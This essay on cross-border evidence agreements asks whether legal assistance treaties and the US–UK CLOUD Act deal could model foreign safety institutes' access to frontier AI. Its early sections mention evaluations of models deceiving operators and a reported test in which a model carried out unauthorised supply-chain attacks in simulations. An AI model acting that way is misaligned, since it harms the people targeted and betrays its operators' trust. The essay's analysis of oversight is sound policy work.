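# Cross-Border Evidence Agreements as Models for Giving Foreign Safety Institutes Access to Frontier AI

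## What foreign testers need and what stands in their way

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the institutes' international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. These institutes most want to test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of those belong to companies in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. "Notable" is a wider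 class than "frontier", so the count, if anything, overstates how many frontier models come from the smaller countries.

An institute in London or Seoul therefore depends on a company abroad, and on that company's government. States have long faced a similar problem with criminal evidence. Police who need bank records or emails from another country can use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government gathers evidence at another's request. Some can use an executive agreement under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets foreign authorities send orders directly to American providers. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty among many states, also has rules for electronic evidence. No comparable agreement lets one state's institute test a model held in another. Whether the evidence agreements could serve as a pattern for one depends on how closely a model resembles a piece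 of evidence, and the resemblance is only partial.

### What an institute does

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, defines evaluations as thorough assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties". These include whether a model would help an attacker, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it tends to deceive its operators. In September 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. A pre-release evaluation involves the same kind of work before the company offers the model to users, while it can still fix or delay it.

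The institute's founding paper concludes that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. The same paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe and does not decide whether systems are released.

AISI also has no legal power to make companies show it a model, so it relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Private evaluators are in much the same position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) finds that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. Even a developer that is generous with access can leave testers with little to plan on. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin,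 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

### Three levels of access

What a test can find depends on how much of the model the tester can access. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the model's responses. This is enough to test some abilities directly. For example, a tester can ask for help with each stage of a cyberattack and judge how far the answers would get an attacker. The company can make this test more accurate by supplying a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide a real ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as black-box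 access, because the tester sees nothing of the model's interior. Testers can't try every prompt, so they may miss dangerous answers. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes 500 attempts has about a 61% chance of never seeing it.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, including log-probabilities, which are scores for how likely the model is to produce a given fragment of text next. A tester can add up the scores for each fragment of the dangerous answer's exact wording to work out how likely the model is to give it, without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues also include some retraining at this level, in which the tester trains the model further on chosen examples to see whether an ability that safety training had suppressed comes back.

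White-box access means full access to the model's weights and documentation. It lets a tester change the model's internal state during a computation and look for behaviour that no prompt had brought out. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods exposed dangerous abilities that testing by prompts had missed altogether. The risks of theft and leakage grow with each level of access. But a tester can do white-box testing without receiving a copy of the model, either through an interface to the developer's servers or at the developer's site.

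The definitions of these labels are not fully settled. Brundage and colleagues move custom retraining from grey-box access to a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which also includes training data, source code and logs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts to set out in some detail what each level includes, but its framework covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers. An agreement between states that promised "grey-box access" without defining it would leave most of the details to be argued over later.

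Testers need enough time as much as they need depth of access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that model developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but rarely long enough to design new ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

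### The limits of a state's own law

A government that did not want to rely on goodwill could pass a law. Its reach would depend on the distinction between making rules about what happens abroad and enforcing them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), predecessor of the International Court of Justice, drew this distinction in *The Case of the SS “Lotus”*. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that only French courts could try him.

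The international court sided with Turkey. It held that a state can be free to judge, on its own territory, acts that took place elsewhere, but that it may not use its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows this. Turkey could therefore try the officer because he was in Constantinople, but its police could not have gone to Marseille to fetch him.

Parliament could forbid the sale in Britain of any AI model that AISI had not tested, and British courts could fine a company's British subsidiary for breaking the rule, but Parliament could not send inspectors into a data centre in Virginia. The power to close a market is real, but a company can respond by staying out. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, gave this reason for resisting a compulsory testing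 law in December 2026. He argued that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States and China that Britain could lose access to the technology if it imposed such a rule on its own. A day earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. Reynolds's argument has some force for a country of Britain's size, but less for a market as large as the European Union.

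Modern treaties keep the territorial rule. Under Article 5 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the text the Council of the European Union circulated in 2025, no party gains a right to perform functions on another's territory that the other's law reserves for its own authorities. Evidence agreements work within the rule by supplying the consent it requires.

The host state, whose law governs the company, can also require the company to refuse by passing a blocking law, which forbids handing certain things to foreign authorities. A French law of 1968, widened in 1980, prohibits giving commercial or technical information for use in foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If one state orders a company to disclose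 information and another forbids it, the company has to break one of their laws. One of the main things an evidence agreement does is remove this conflict for requests that meet agreed conditions.

A host state can sometimes delay foreign testers' access without a law. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Access resumed after 17 days.

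A request thus involves at least three parties: the requesting state (whose authority or institute wants access), the host state, and the company. Their interests align differently from case to case, so a company may welcome a foreign test that its government dislikes, or resist one that its government would allow. A request also affects people who usually have no say in it. A request for emails affects the account holder and perhaps a suspect. When the request is to test a model, the people affected include users whose conversations are in the company's logs and the public of the requesting state, who may be harmed if a dangerous model is released untested.

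### How a model differs from evidence

Evidence is usually a copy of an existing record about a past act. A bank prints statements, or an email provider exports six months of messages, and after sending the copy the holder has little more to do.

Some AI material fits this description well. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a study of how to investigate AI systems after an incident, lists the records a business typically holds when it runs another company's model. These include logs of the model's outputs, the prompts in force, and traces of each action an AI agent took. If an agent had broken into a firm's network, police abroad could seek these records much as they seek emails. An outside regulator investigating after an incident typically starts with only black-box access and needs the holder's cooperation for anything deeper.

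The UN convention's definition of "electronic data" would probably cover a model's files, because it includes programs that make a computer system perform a function. But under Article 3, the convention's rules on sharing electronic evidence serve criminal investigations and proceedings, and there is normally no crime to investigate before a model's release.

Unlike a stored email, evaluation results do not exist until a tester produces them by running the model repeatedly. Someone must supply the computing power, keep the model available and answer questions when a test goes wrong. The model, unlike the email, may also change in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may alter a model so much during a 20-day evaluation that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators saw.

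Both the company and the foreign government have secrets to protect. A police request reveals something about the investigation behind it, but a government's tests of, say, whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous or classified knowledge. If the tests run on the company's servers, the company may be able to read them.

The last difference is that a use limitation, a rule that the recipient may use the material only for the stated purpose, protects copied emails better than copied model weights. Nobody can recall either one, but a court can enforce the rule for an email by refusing to admit it as evidence, which removes much of its value for other purposes. Whatever a court decides, someone with copied weights can still run the model, strip out its safeguards and pass it on.

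Foreign institutes can test open-weight models without an access agreement, because the developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about level with closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But testers who wait for the weights to be published miss the chance to evaluate the model before release, and the developer cannot take the weights back if the results are bad.

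### Results, access or weights

"Sharing a model" can mean three things that differ a great deal in what they cost the host state.

The host's own institute, or the company, might share test results. A report on completed tests is a record, so it can be sent abroad much as evidence is. AISI's founding paper anticipated sharing results with other countries where a model would be used, as far as security allowed. But the recipient has to trust whoever ran the tests and know how they were run. The institutes' network completed guidance in 2026 on test settings, scoring and logs, which is meant to help with this by making evaluations easier to compare. Some details will not be shared in any case. In a piece for the same network, Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material such as test data on chemical and biological hazards.

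Access to the model lets the requesting state run its own tests, including those it would not show to another state's institute. The company keeps the weights, and it or the host government can end the arrangement at any time, so access is easier to grant but riskier for the requesting state to rely on.

A copy of the weights would free the foreign institute from this dependence, and for that reason a host state would be most reluctant to hand one over. White-box tests can run while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which weakens the technical case for a copy. An institute might still want its own copy for reasons of trust, because it expects to lose access or will not let the developer watch its tests.

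### What an agreement has to settle

Whatever access a state wants, whether to a bank record or a model, an agreement has to settle four questions. The first is who may ask. Evidence treaties serve prosecutors, police and courts, so an institute that is not a regulator under its founding paper may have no standing under any of them. The second is whether the host state, the company or both may refuse, and on what grounds. The third is how to protect the secrets of the tester, the company and the host state. The fourth is how long everything takes. A bank record will usually be unchanged a year later, but a pre-release evaluation has to finish before the release date. If the testing alone needs 20 business days and deciding whether to allow it takes months, the model will usually be released before the evaluation is finished.

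## Mutual legal assistance treaties

Before mutual legal assistance treaties, a court that needed evidence from abroad sent a foreign court a letter rogatory, a formal request for help that the foreign court could grant as a courtesy or ignore. The first American treaty of this kind, with Switzerland, came into force in 1977. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with the United Kingdom on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (1996) quotes a Justice Department official as saying that the treaties' main advantage was to turn this courtesy into an obligation. AISI's access to American models still rests on goodwill, as help with foreign evidence did under letters rogatory.

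Britain and the United States began talks on their treaty in 1985 and formal negotiations in 1989, and signed it in January 1994. The International Enforcement Law Reporter's *U.S. and UK Agree on Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty* (1994) cites the time this took as a sign of how hard it is to settle such principles, even between friendly states with similar legal systems. According to Hansard (1996), the record of Britain's Parliament, the treaty came into force in December 1996. Amendments based on an agreement between the United States and the European Union followed in 2010, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Instrument as contemplated by Article 3(2) of the Agreement* (2009) sets out the combined text. The UK government's *Treaty List August 2026* (2026) still includes the United States.

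### From a detective to an email provider

Suppose a detective in Manchester is investigating an extortion ring and wants six months of emails from a suspect's account with a Californian provider. American law forbids the provider to give message contents to a foreign government without an American court order, and breaking this rule can be a felony. The rule used to apply even when the user, the crime and the victim were all in Britain, according to *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

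The detective's request therefore goes first to the Home Office, Britain's central authority, which sends and receives such requests. Under Article 4, the request must name the authority conducting the proceedings, summarise the facts, describe the evidence sought and state its purpose. The Home Office sends it to the American central authority, the Office of International Affairs in the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The two offices can correspond by email. In urgent cases they can start with a phone call, as long as written confirmation follows within ten days.

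Lawyers in the American office check the request against the treaty and can ask for more information. Because the detective wants the contents of messages, the lawyers will need a search warrant. Article 14 requires a request for a search to include "information justifying such action under the laws of the Requested Party". In the United States this means probable cause, which is a set of facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect the search to turn up evidence of a crime. A threat that a victim had received from that account would probably be enough, but a rumour that the suspect is involved would not. Many foreign investigators are used to a different test, and the Office of International Affairs has a cyber unit that trains them in the American one.

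Once the request is in order, a Justice Department lawyer takes it to a federal court, at no charge to Britain. If the judge grants the warrant, the provider obeys it as it would any other American warrant. An employee can certify the records on a form attached to the treaty, and the British court needs no further proof that they are authentic. The two central authorities pass the emails back to Manchester.

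Britain may use evidence obtained from the United States under their mutual legal assistance treaty in criminal investigations and proceedings, in directly related civil or administrative proceedings, and "for preventing an immediate and serious threat to its public security". Any other use needs American consent, unless the material has already become public through a permitted use. The original 1994 rule was stricter, limiting use to the purpose stated in the request. The United States can add conditions in a particular case and ask Britain to report how it has used the evidence.

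Article 15 also obliges Britain to return documents and articles as soon as practicable, unless the United States waives the requirement. The negotiators expected routine waivers for everything except original records and objects of some intrinsic value. They were thinking of paper and physical exhibits. Returning a digital file, such as a model's weights, achieves little if the recipient has kept a copy.

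The treaty also protects the requesting state's secrets. If Britain asks, the United States must keep confidential "any information which might indicate that a request has been made". If the United States can't carry out the request without revealing that information, Britain decides whether to go ahead. A safety institute would value such a rule if it did not want a developer's competitors or a hostile government to know which model it was worried about. But confidentiality has a constitutional limit when Britain is supplying the evidence. If evidence it had supplied for one American case tended to clear the defendant in another, American prosecutors might have to disclose it, and the two governments accepted this in an exchange of notes.

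### Grounds for refusal

Article 3 allows a central authority to refuse a request that, in its state's opinion, would harm its "sovereignty, security, or other essential interests" or go against a major public policy. Under this wording, the requested state judges its own interests, and the treaty provides for consultation but not for an arbitrator who could overrule it. The other, narrower grounds for refusal cover political offences, purely military offences, and suspects whom a court has already acquitted or convicted of the same offence.

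In notes exchanged at the signing, the two governments agreed that "public policy" includes a state's opposition to what it regards as objectionable claims by the other to jurisdiction outside its own borders. Britain had in mind American "re-export" cases, in which the United States seeks to control goods after they have left its territory, and warned that it might not help with them. The United States could refuse help on the same ground if a British law claimed authority over AI models in American data centres.

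Before refusing a request, a central authority must consult its counterpart about whether it could help subject to conditions. If it still refuses, it must give reasons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee gives the example of information that the requesting state could use in either an ordinary criminal case or a political prosecution. The requested state could supply the information on the condition that it be used only in the ordinary case.

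The mutual legal assistance treaty between the United States and Britain largely omits dual criminality, a common ground for refusal in extradition treaties, which requires that the conduct under investigation be a crime in both states. The negotiators rejected it as a general rule, but they excluded competition cases from the treaty, partly because Britain did not then enforce competition law with criminal penalties. In 2001 the two governments extended the treaty to these cases by amending a side letter, without renegotiating the treaty itself. In Hansard's *UK/US Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty*, the minister explained that Britain wanted more cooperation against international cartels and no longer thought the exclusion justified.

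A requirement close to dual criminality still applies to the most intrusive measures. A state may refuse a search if its own authorities could not search in similar circumstances. Under a clause on tracing bank accounts, states are obliged to help only with money laundering and terrorist activity that both punish, and with other crimes of which they notify each other.

Only governments can invoke these grounds. Article 1 gives private persons no right to block a request, so a provider can't object that a request breaches the treaty, though it can contest the warrant under American law. The treaty also offers little protection to a developer whose main asset is a set of model weights. The closest it comes to protecting trade secrets is Article 14, which lets the requested state set terms to protect third parties' interests in a seized item.

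### How long a request takes

People usually quote an average of ten months. The figure comes from a 2013 report by a review group that President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It is now badly out of date, but the 2024 CSIS paper still relied on it.

More recent official evidence describes the American office's workload but does not update the average. In the Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission*, the Criminal Division reports that its Office of International Affairs "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and risks longer response times. It cites the French hunt for Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker whose associates killed two French officials while freeing him from a prison convoy. For that investigation alone, the office carried out dozens of French requests covering more than 175 electronic accounts.

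Former Justice Department lawyers gave much the same account in Bloomberg Law's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit* (2024), describing piles of requests that kept growing even in better times. Their support matters because departments asking for money have a reason to sound overworked. The budget's three new programme requests, for 14 posts in all, are for securities fraud, trade fraud and online child exploitation rather than for the office, although general adjustments would add another 90 posts across the division.

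Requests under these treaties don't have to be slow. In a fraud trial in Texas in the 1990s, American prosecutors asked Panama for bank records shortly before they needed them, and Panama produced them promptly. Much of the delay in the system comes from the number of requests reaching one office in Washington, because American companies hold so many of the world's emails. Frontier models are also concentrated in a few countries, but an agreement on them would involve far fewer requests, perhaps a few dozen a year from all the institutes together.

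Foreign police often gave up on using the treaties to get electronic records. Some governments instead considered laws that would force companies to store data locally, or harassed and arrested the companies' employees.

### The Microsoft Ireland case

The United States also found the treaties too slow when it was the one requesting evidence. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft supplied the account information it held in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland and that prosecutors should use the American treaty with Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland. The Irish government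 told the courts that it would consider a treaty request as quickly as possible.

In 2016 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Microsoft, holding that warrants under the Stored Communications Act could not compel a company to produce data stored exclusively abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. The following month Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which required American providers to produce data wherever they stored it, and the Court then dismissed the case as moot.

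The dispute was hard because both proposed rules had awkward results. Under a rule based on where data is stored, an American investigating an American suspect may need Ireland's help merely because a company's software put the messages on a server there. Under a rule based on who controls the data, a state can obtain material from another's territory without asking its government, which is close to what the *Lotus* judgment forbids. Mutual legal assistance treaties are based on the assumption that evidence has a location and that requests should go to the state in charge of that location. This assumption is also hard to apply to a frontier model, because a Californian developer may run identical copies in several countries.

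Article 18 of the US–UK treaty sets out a procedure for this kind of dispute. A state that wants to enforce an order requiring someone in the other country to act must first consult the other government if the treaty could have supplied the same help. If the talks fail or take too long, either side can give written notice. The state may enforce its order 21 days after the notice, provided that at least 60 days have passed since the request for consultations. Warren Christopher, then secretary of state, called the procedure novel when he submitted the treaty, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with the United Kingdom on Mutual Legal Assistance on Criminal Matters* (1995).

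The article delays such orders but does not ban them, which was less than Britain had hoped for. But Britain obtained a promise that the Justice Department would tell federal prosecutors to follow the procedure before seeking subpoenas for evidence in Britain. America's power to act unilaterally may explain why the treaties exist. Ethan Nadelmann, a scholar of international policing whom the Senate Foreign Relations Committee quotes, argued that many governments negotiated mainly to curb that power. An institute seeking access to American models has no such power to trade away, except its government's threat to close a market.

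### A request for two weeks of testing

If AISI learned that an American company would release a new model in a month and asked for two weeks of pre-release testing through the treaty, the request would fail at the Home Office. The request must name the authority conducting the proceedings, and "proceedings" means criminal matters. AISI could not meet this requirement because there would be no crime and no prosecutor.

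The amendment that extended the treaty to administrative authorities comes closest to covering AISI. It applies when an authority is investigating conduct with a view to prosecuting it or referring it to prosecutors, and excludes cases where the authority expects neither. AISI is not a regulator and would be examining a product that nobody had yet used. Article 1 lets the central authorities agree on "such other assistance" as they like, but this only adds to the kinds of help available, which must still be for a criminal matter.

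Even a real crime would do little to help a foreign safety institute gain access to a frontier model. If one of the company's earlier models had broken into a British firm's network, an American judge might well grant a warrant for the logs, but that warrant would not entitle anyone to examine the company's next model.

Even if both governments dropped the requirement of a criminal purpose, an American judge would still have to ask what crime the search was likely to reveal evidence of, and there would be none. The United States could also refuse under Article 14 if its own authorities had no power to search a developer merely because a release was approaching. An order to produce documents might obtain the company's existing test reports, but AISI wants to run new tests. The treaty's certificate for business records is meant for records the company made in the regular course of business,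 which would not include the results of a foreign government's experiments. Under Article 6, the requested state normally pays for carrying out a request, so American taxpayers might pay for the computing power used in British tests unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

If an institute applied for access a month before a model's release, permission would arrive about nine months after the release at the old ten-month average. A process ten times faster would still take the whole month and leave no time for the tests. Applying much earlier would not solve this, because the model might not yet exist in close to its final form. In AISI's tests, two open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, so by the time a ten-month request succeeded, anyone might be able to download a model with equal cyber abilities.

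Some parts of the treaty would suit an institute better than its main procedure does. Under Article 5, the requested state must follow the method specified in the request where its law allows, and must help named people from the requesting state take part. The negotiators explained the rule on methods partly by pointing to forensic examination, where the wrong handling can spoil a scientific test. An access agreement could use the same rule to let AISI choose the test settings and have its staff present. The treaty's form for seized articles, on which each official records any change in an item's condition, could be adapted to record which version of a model the testers had seen.

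Joint investigative teams, which the amendments introduced, come closer still. Officials from both countries work together on terms agreed beforehand, and when the team needs something done in one country, the member from that country asks their own authorities to do it, without a treaty request. AISI could form a similar team with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American members would arrange access at home, and the British members would bring their own tests. This would avoid a new request for each model, but it would give AISI no more access than CAISI could obtain.

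### What the host state's review protects

Some of the delay comes from review that protects the people whose messages are sought. The CSIS paper gives the hypothetical example of Iran ordering Microsoft to tap the email account of a dissident who had organised a protest. Because of the American blocking law, Microsoft could refuse and truthfully say that it had no choice. Under a treaty, a government lawyer and then a judge review each request before a foreign state gets anyone's messages. The account holder usually doesn't know about the request and has no other protection at that point.

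Through the review, the host government also learns what foreign states are asking of its companies. Salgado (2025), in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, told a House subcommittee that the US government loses this information when requests go directly to companies. Salgado, a former Google lawyer and co-author of the CSIS paper, wants more agreements that allow direct requests, so his defence of the older system's oversight carries some weight.

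How much of this applies to models depends on the request. An unreleased model has few users whose privacy a judge could protect, so requiring a warrant for each test would mostly add delay. If an institute wanted users' conversations from a company's logs, the case for requiring a judge's approval would be as strong as it is for email. A host state also has good national security reasons to ask who will see a model's most dangerous abilities and whether the tests could expose its weights.

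Of the regimes that might serve as a template for access agreements, mutual legal assistance treaties have the most developed rules on refusal. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI, no agreement obliged it to consult London first or to consider whether access could continue under conditions. A clause like Article 3 would have created both duties. Article 20, which requires six months' notice to leave the treaty, would have added some stability. Neither would have guaranteed access, because the United States would still have decided what its own essential interests were. The treaty also sets no deadline for consultations before a refusal, so a host state could follow every article and still be in consultations when the model was released.

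## The US–UK Data Access Agreement under the CLOUD Act

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, or CLOUD Act, lets the authorities of approved countries send orders directly to American companies instead of going through the treaties' slow review.

The better-known half of the act concerns American investigators. Section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires providers of email, messaging and cloud services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether they store it inside or outside the United States. This rule ended the Microsoft Ireland case, and it applies even if the country where the data is stored has no agreement with the United States.

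Section 2523 lifts the ban on giving message contents to foreign governments when investigators come from a state that has signed an executive agreement, which the US executive makes under existing law without a Senate treaty vote. CSIS explains the reasoning with the example of a murder in Japan. If Japanese police want the Gmail messages of two Japanese suspects, it is hard to name an American interest that the ban protects. Lifting the ban allows Google to comply but does not require it to.

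### How a state qualifies

Before an agreement can take effect, the Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, must certify to Congress that the partner country meets the conditions in the U.S. Code. The main condition is that the country's law, both as written and as applied, robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. The Attorney General must consider whether the country has adequate laws on cybercrime and electronic evidence, which it can show by belonging to the Budapest Convention. Other factors are its respect for the rule of law and human rights, its oversight of the agencies that will seek data, its openness about what they collect, and its commitment to the free flow of information online.

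The partner must also have procedures that limit how much information about Americans it acquires, keeps and passes on. It must give American authorities reciprocal access and let the United States review its compliance. The agreement must limit individual orders in several ways, and it may not require companies to be able to decrypt data.

Congress then has 180 days to object, and if it does nothing the agreement can enter into force. To block it, both houses must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Blocking an agreement that the president wants would therefore normally take two-thirds of each house, whereas a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. No court may review the certification. Every five years the Attorney General must decide whether to renew it and, if so, report to Congress on any "problems or controversies". If the certification lapses, the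 agreement no longer qualifies. Any revision of the text counts as a new agreement, which needs a new certification and a 90-day review.

The United States reviews the partner's legal system every few years instead of reviewing each request. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) noted that commentators disagreed about whether the act's many conditions would protect privacy and human rights well enough without a review of each request.

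Even Britain took years to qualify for a CLOUD Act agreement. The British government began adapting its surveillance law for such an agreement as early as 2013, according to *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025). The two governments signed in October 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) sent the text to Congress that December, and the agreement entered into force in October 2022. An agreement on model access that took as long would come too late for the models that prompted it, which would be several generations old by then.

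### The detective's shorter route

The Manchester detective who wanted six months of emails from a Californian provider can now apply to a British judge for an overseas production order instead of using the treaty, under a 2019 act that Parliament passed for this purpose. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, a British "Designated Authority", which the home secretary chooses, checks the order, certifies that it complies with the agreement and sends it to the provider. The provider sends the emails directly to that authority, and no American official or judge has to see the order.

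The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years under the law of the state issuing the order. Blackmail qualifies, since its maximum sentence in England is 14 years. The agreement does not require dual criminality, so the conduct need not be a crime in California. An order can also be used to prevent or detect a serious crime, so the police need not be planning a prosecution.

Each order must identify a specific account, person, device or similar target, and neither state may intentionally target the other's people, though the two bans differ in scope. Britain may not target American citizens or permanent residents anywhere in the world, or anyone located in the United States. The United States may not target anyone located in Britain, but it may target a British citizen living in Spain. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Home Office attributed this difference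 to EU rules that forbade discrimination between citizens of different member states. If the Manchester suspect turned out to be American, the detective would have to use the treaty instead. The detective also could not order the disclosure of a British friend's emails to learn about the American.

The agreement replaces probable cause with "a reasonable justification based on articulable and credible facts", so British investigators no longer have to satisfy an American test. A court or other independent authority must be able to review the order, either before it is enforced or during proceedings about its enforcement. The agreement also covers live interception, but only for a limited time and only if a less intrusive method would not produce the same information. British agencies must store unreviewed messages on a secure system, let only trained staff see them, and seal or delete irrelevant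 material. The United States must approve these procedures.

A provider that reasonably believes an order falls outside the agreement can object to the British authority and, if that fails, to the American one. If the American authority sides with the provider, the agreement does not apply to that order. This gives companies a formal role they lack under the mutual legal assistance treaty. However, a provider can judge an order only from the information it has, and Deedman and Propp report that providers in both countries have asked for more information than they normally receive with a domestic order. A provider can also decline to comply. The order's legal force comes only from British law, and no American court will enforce it under the agreement.

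Police could probably use the agreement to obtain a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, because it covers data that a company stores or processes for a user. AISI could not use it to obtain a model for testing, because a developer's weights are its own property and not a user's data. If the developer stored them on another company's cloud, it would be the user, but the agreement bars targeting corporations incorporated in the United States. AISI would also have no serious crime to name, as the agreement requires.

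### Vetoes over the use of evidence

Under the treaty, a state can refuse a request to protect its essential interests. The agreement removes the host government from individual requests, so it protects some of these interests later, when prosecutors want to use the data in court.

Because Britain objects to the death penalty, American prosecutors must get permission from the British authority before using data from a British provider to prosecute an offence for which they seek a death sentence. The United States has a similar power over British prosecutions that raise concerns about free speech. A side letter lists British offences that may raise these concerns, including encouraging terrorism, stirring up racial hatred, sending grossly offensive messages and, where journalism is involved, disclosing official secrets. The United States can add statutes to the list by written notice, without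 British consent. Either government can attach conditions to its permission.

In a separate letter, the United States promised to inform Britain if it intended to use the agreement to support a detention or military trial at Guantanamo Bay, but Britain did not obtain a veto.

A veto over use would do little to protect copied weights, but a host state might reasonably want a veto over publishing test results, for example when a report would explain how to defeat a model's safeguards. A host state that could rely on this veto might be more willing to allow the tests. The agreement also forbids passing data to a third country without the host's consent, and this rule could apply to test results with little change.

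### The imbalance in requests

*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) describes the Justice Department's first report to Congress on the agreement. By October 2024, two years after the agreement took effect, Britain had sent American providers 20,142 requests, about 320 times the 63 that the United States had sent British providers.

Most of this follows from where the companies are. Richard Downing, then a deputy assistant attorney general, told European lawyers that the vast majority of major providers were already under American jurisdiction. The United States has little to request from Britain, because British providers are mainly telephone companies with few users abroad and the agreement bars American orders from targeting anyone in Britain.

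The two states also use the agreement for different purposes. All but one of the American requests were for stored information. Britain made 20,105 requests under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, its main surveillance law, and only 37 through production orders of the kind the Manchester detective would use. Salgado describes the 20,105 as mostly wiretap orders. Deedman and Propp add that British interception warrants also cover stored messages, and that some agencies have no power to seek a production order, so the figure overstates the amount of live wiretapping. Still, British courts will not normally admit intercepted material as evidence, which means Britain has used the agreement overwhelmingly for intelligence.

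This helps explain why the agreement has not achieved one of Congress's aims, which was to reduce the workload of the American office that handles treaty requests. The treaty cannot be used for wiretaps, so wiretap requests under the agreement did not replace any treaty requests, and Britain kept sending those at the same rate as before. Salgado points out that the agreement has probably saved the British treaty office more work than the American one, since 62 of the 63 American requests could otherwise have gone through the treaty.

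The British government says the agreement contributed in the first half of 2024 to 368 arrests, the seizure of 3.5 tons of drugs and 94 firearms, and the identification of 41 threats to life. These results are substantial, but the report to Congress does not give the share of requests that produced anything useful, so nobody outside the two governments can judge whether 20,000 requests were needed.

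The Justice Department's main complaint was that some British providers were reluctant to answer American requests. They feared liability under British data protection law, and some would have preferred a British legal duty to comply, which would have given them a clear basis for handing over customers' data. So lifting a blocking law may not secure a company's cooperation if the company still sees a legal risk. An AI developer whose government allowed foreign testing might similarly hesitate because of export controls or its contracts with customers.

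A US–UK agreement on access to models would be just as lopsided, because Britain has few frontier models for Americans to test. The United States accepted the imbalance in the CLOUD Act because it hoped for fewer treaty requests and less foreign pressure on its companies. It would need a comparable reason to accept an imbalance in testing.

### Renewal and other partners

In late 2024 the United States renewed its certification that Britain still qualifies for the agreement, which Salgado and others describe as renewing the agreement itself. The next certification is due around the end of 2029. The agreement is in force as of late 2026, but its first five-year term under Article 17 ends in October 2027 unless the two governments extend it by exchanging diplomatic notes. Either side can also terminate it on one month's notice, whereas the mutual legal assistance treaty requires six months.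 After expiry or termination, the two states may keep using data they have already received, under the same safeguards.

Australia is the only other country with an agreement of this kind. It signed in December 2021, and the agreement took effect in 2024. In June 2025 Salgado told Congress that, according to company reports, Australia used its agreement much less than Britain did, and that the arrangement did not seem fully operational. Long-running talks with Canada and the European Union were still under way then. The EU did not want its members to be able to request live interception, so its agreement would be narrower than the British one.

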